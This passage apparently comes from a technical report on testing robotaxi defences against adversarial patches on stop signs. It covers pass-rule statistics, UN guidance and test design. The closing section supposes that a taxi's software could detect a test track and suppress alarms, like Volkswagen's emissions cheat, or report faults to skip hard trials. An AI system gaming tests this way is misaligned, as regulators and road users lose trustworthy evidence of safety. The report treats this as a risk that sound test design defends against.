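- In a missed stop, it fails to confirm the sign and does not brake for it.

For safe and marginal stops, they also recorded the distance to the line. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD. With the patch on the sign, the undefended car did much worse at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops when the patch's brightness was adjusted 60 per cent of the way to match its surroundings, and more than 10 per cent when it matched them fully.

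With the default patch, which had a 50 per cent adjustment, neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II did in rare cases because it had too few frames in which to start following the sign. Its results at that speed worsened when perception ran at 5 to 10 frames a second instead of 20. The example taxi reads its camera 10 times a second and drives at 50 km/h, so these results do not show that AdROD-II would be fast enough for it.

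The scores need changes before a drafter can use them for fallback stops. A car that recognises the sign late and halts in the middle of the junction fits none of the three categories well. The test should define how far beyond the line a marginal stop may end, or count every stop beyond the line as a failure, as the taxi's requirement does. Testers should also record the deceleration, the gap to a following vehicle and whether the taxi signalled its intention.

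If the taxi stops at a mapped sign, that does not prove its detector worked, because the map alone would make it stop there. Testers must check the taxi's log for the alarm as well as checking that it stopped. They should then test what the taxi does after an alarm, including when the map resolves the doubt, when a laser has blinded the camera, and when no remote operator answers. The taxi should drive on in the first case and stay where it is in the other two.

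The UN rules leave the number of fallback tests largely to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a European Commission proposal of 30 April 2026 on interpreting paragraph 7.3.2.14 of Regulation No. 185 refers to a "sufficient" scope of tests on the fallback response and encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. The proposal removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A companion proposal from the same day, also in GlobalAutoRegs' collection, still encourages manufacturers to provide calculations for the number of participants in user tests.

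The guidance is not yet final. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan to discuss the document at WP.29 in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the latest version is dated 13 November. Its explanation of paragraph 7.3.2.14 is the one to check before citing the April wording. The May 2026 draft was meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. If that is still true of the final version, restoring the statistical methods would not make them binding, so a minimum number of trials should be set in the requirement itself.

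### Induced stops

Testers should next try to stop the taxi with things that a careful human driver would drive past. They could put an octagonal plate beside an open road, leave boxes next to the lane or project a sign onto a wall. AdROD's results do not help with this test, because AdROD addresses attacks that hide real objects rather than create false ones.

Testers should send several taxis past the same object one after another, since one taxi cannot show whether the fleet learns from the first stop. They should check that the fleet keeps to the limits of two taxis per object and two minutes per stop. The remote operators should be working an ordinary shift and not know about the test. A second run should add a backlog of requests like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

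The comparison with human drivers also needs evidence. Testers can ask 20 people to drive past the object without telling them what is being tested. If nobody stops, the true share of drivers who would stop could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty drivers are therefore enough to show a clear difference if every taxi stops.

The team that adapts its attacks should also try to cause stops. Its tests don't produce a reliable rate for these stops or for missed attacks. The authority should instead take the best stop-causing attack the team finds and judge how long it blocks the street and how many taxis it stops.

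### The pass rule

A rule that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good vehicles. A detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. If the rule allows two misses in 124 trials, its chance of passing rises to 87 per cent, and a pass is equally strong evidence that a detector catches at least 95 per cent of attacks.

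| Limit to show at 95 per cent confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent detection | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| 99 per cent detection | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| One unnecessary slowdown per 100 hours | 300 hours | 470 hours | 630 hours |
| One unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 47,000 hours | 63,000 hours |

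The manufacturer should choose a column before testing starts. If it could keep adding trials until the results looked good, the stated confidence would be too high. Retests cause the same problem. A detector that catches exactly 95 per cent of attacks has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing the 59-trial test in one attempt, but a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. A retest should therefore require a documented change to the vehicle, and the authority should see the results of every attempt.

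Proposed UN guidance on tests by an assessor, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would give the manufacturer the results of a failed test and let it run the same test again. If it gets consistent results, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. This works well for a braking fault, but for a perception attack it could mean giving the manufacturer the stickers that fooled the taxi. The retest should include those stickers to confirm the repair, and a new random set to check that the remedy also works against others.

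### How an unsafe vehicle can pass

A manufacturer can tune its detector to the test attacks without meaning to. Wu and colleagues tested a network that had been trained on stop signs with patches. Attacks on stop signs succeeded in only 9 to 19 per cent of images, but attacks that hid cars succeeded in 50 to 61 per cent. The authority should therefore keep some attack designs secret and replace them regularly.

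Where a test starts can also make an attack easier to detect. AdROD-II must recognise an object at least once before it can detect that the object has disappeared. A long, straight approach gives it time to do this, but it may never recognise a sign that comes into view around a bend. In some trials, the attack should therefore already be working when the sign first becomes visible.

An alarm can meet the time limit and still come too late on a wet road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* judges perception by whether it recognises a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt with poor grip. On the same wet surface, the taxi's 3.4-second limit for the second alarm would shrink to about 2.7 seconds, even though the taxi would already have slowed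 to 30 km/h. An alarm after 3 seconds would pass on a dry track, but on the wet road the taxi would stop about 2 m beyond the line. Testers should repeat the braking runs on the most slippery surface in the ODD.

Some tests count any standstill as a success. A taxi could pass such a test even if it halted on a railway crossing or braked so hard that a following car would hit it. Neither problem shows up on an empty test track. Testers should mark crossings and junctions on the track, have an instrumented vehicle follow the taxi, and fail any stop in a place the requirement excludes.

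The software may also suppress alarms during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and a taxi's software could similarly detect a test track from the vehicle's position. To prevent this, the authority should verify the software version before and after each test and run some trials unannounced on public roads. During the 30,000 hours of ordinary driving, it can secretly place altered signs along the routes. If the taxis detected such signs on the track but record no alarms for them on the road, someone has probably changed the thresholds.

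Discarding runs can have the same effect. Under FMVSS 127, vehicles are not tested while the warning light for a braking-system malfunction is on. If attack tests used the same rule, a taxi could avoid difficult trials by reporting a fault near suspicious signs. Every run should therefore count, with a fault report and safe stop scored as a success if the sign was altered and as an unnecessary stop if it was clean.
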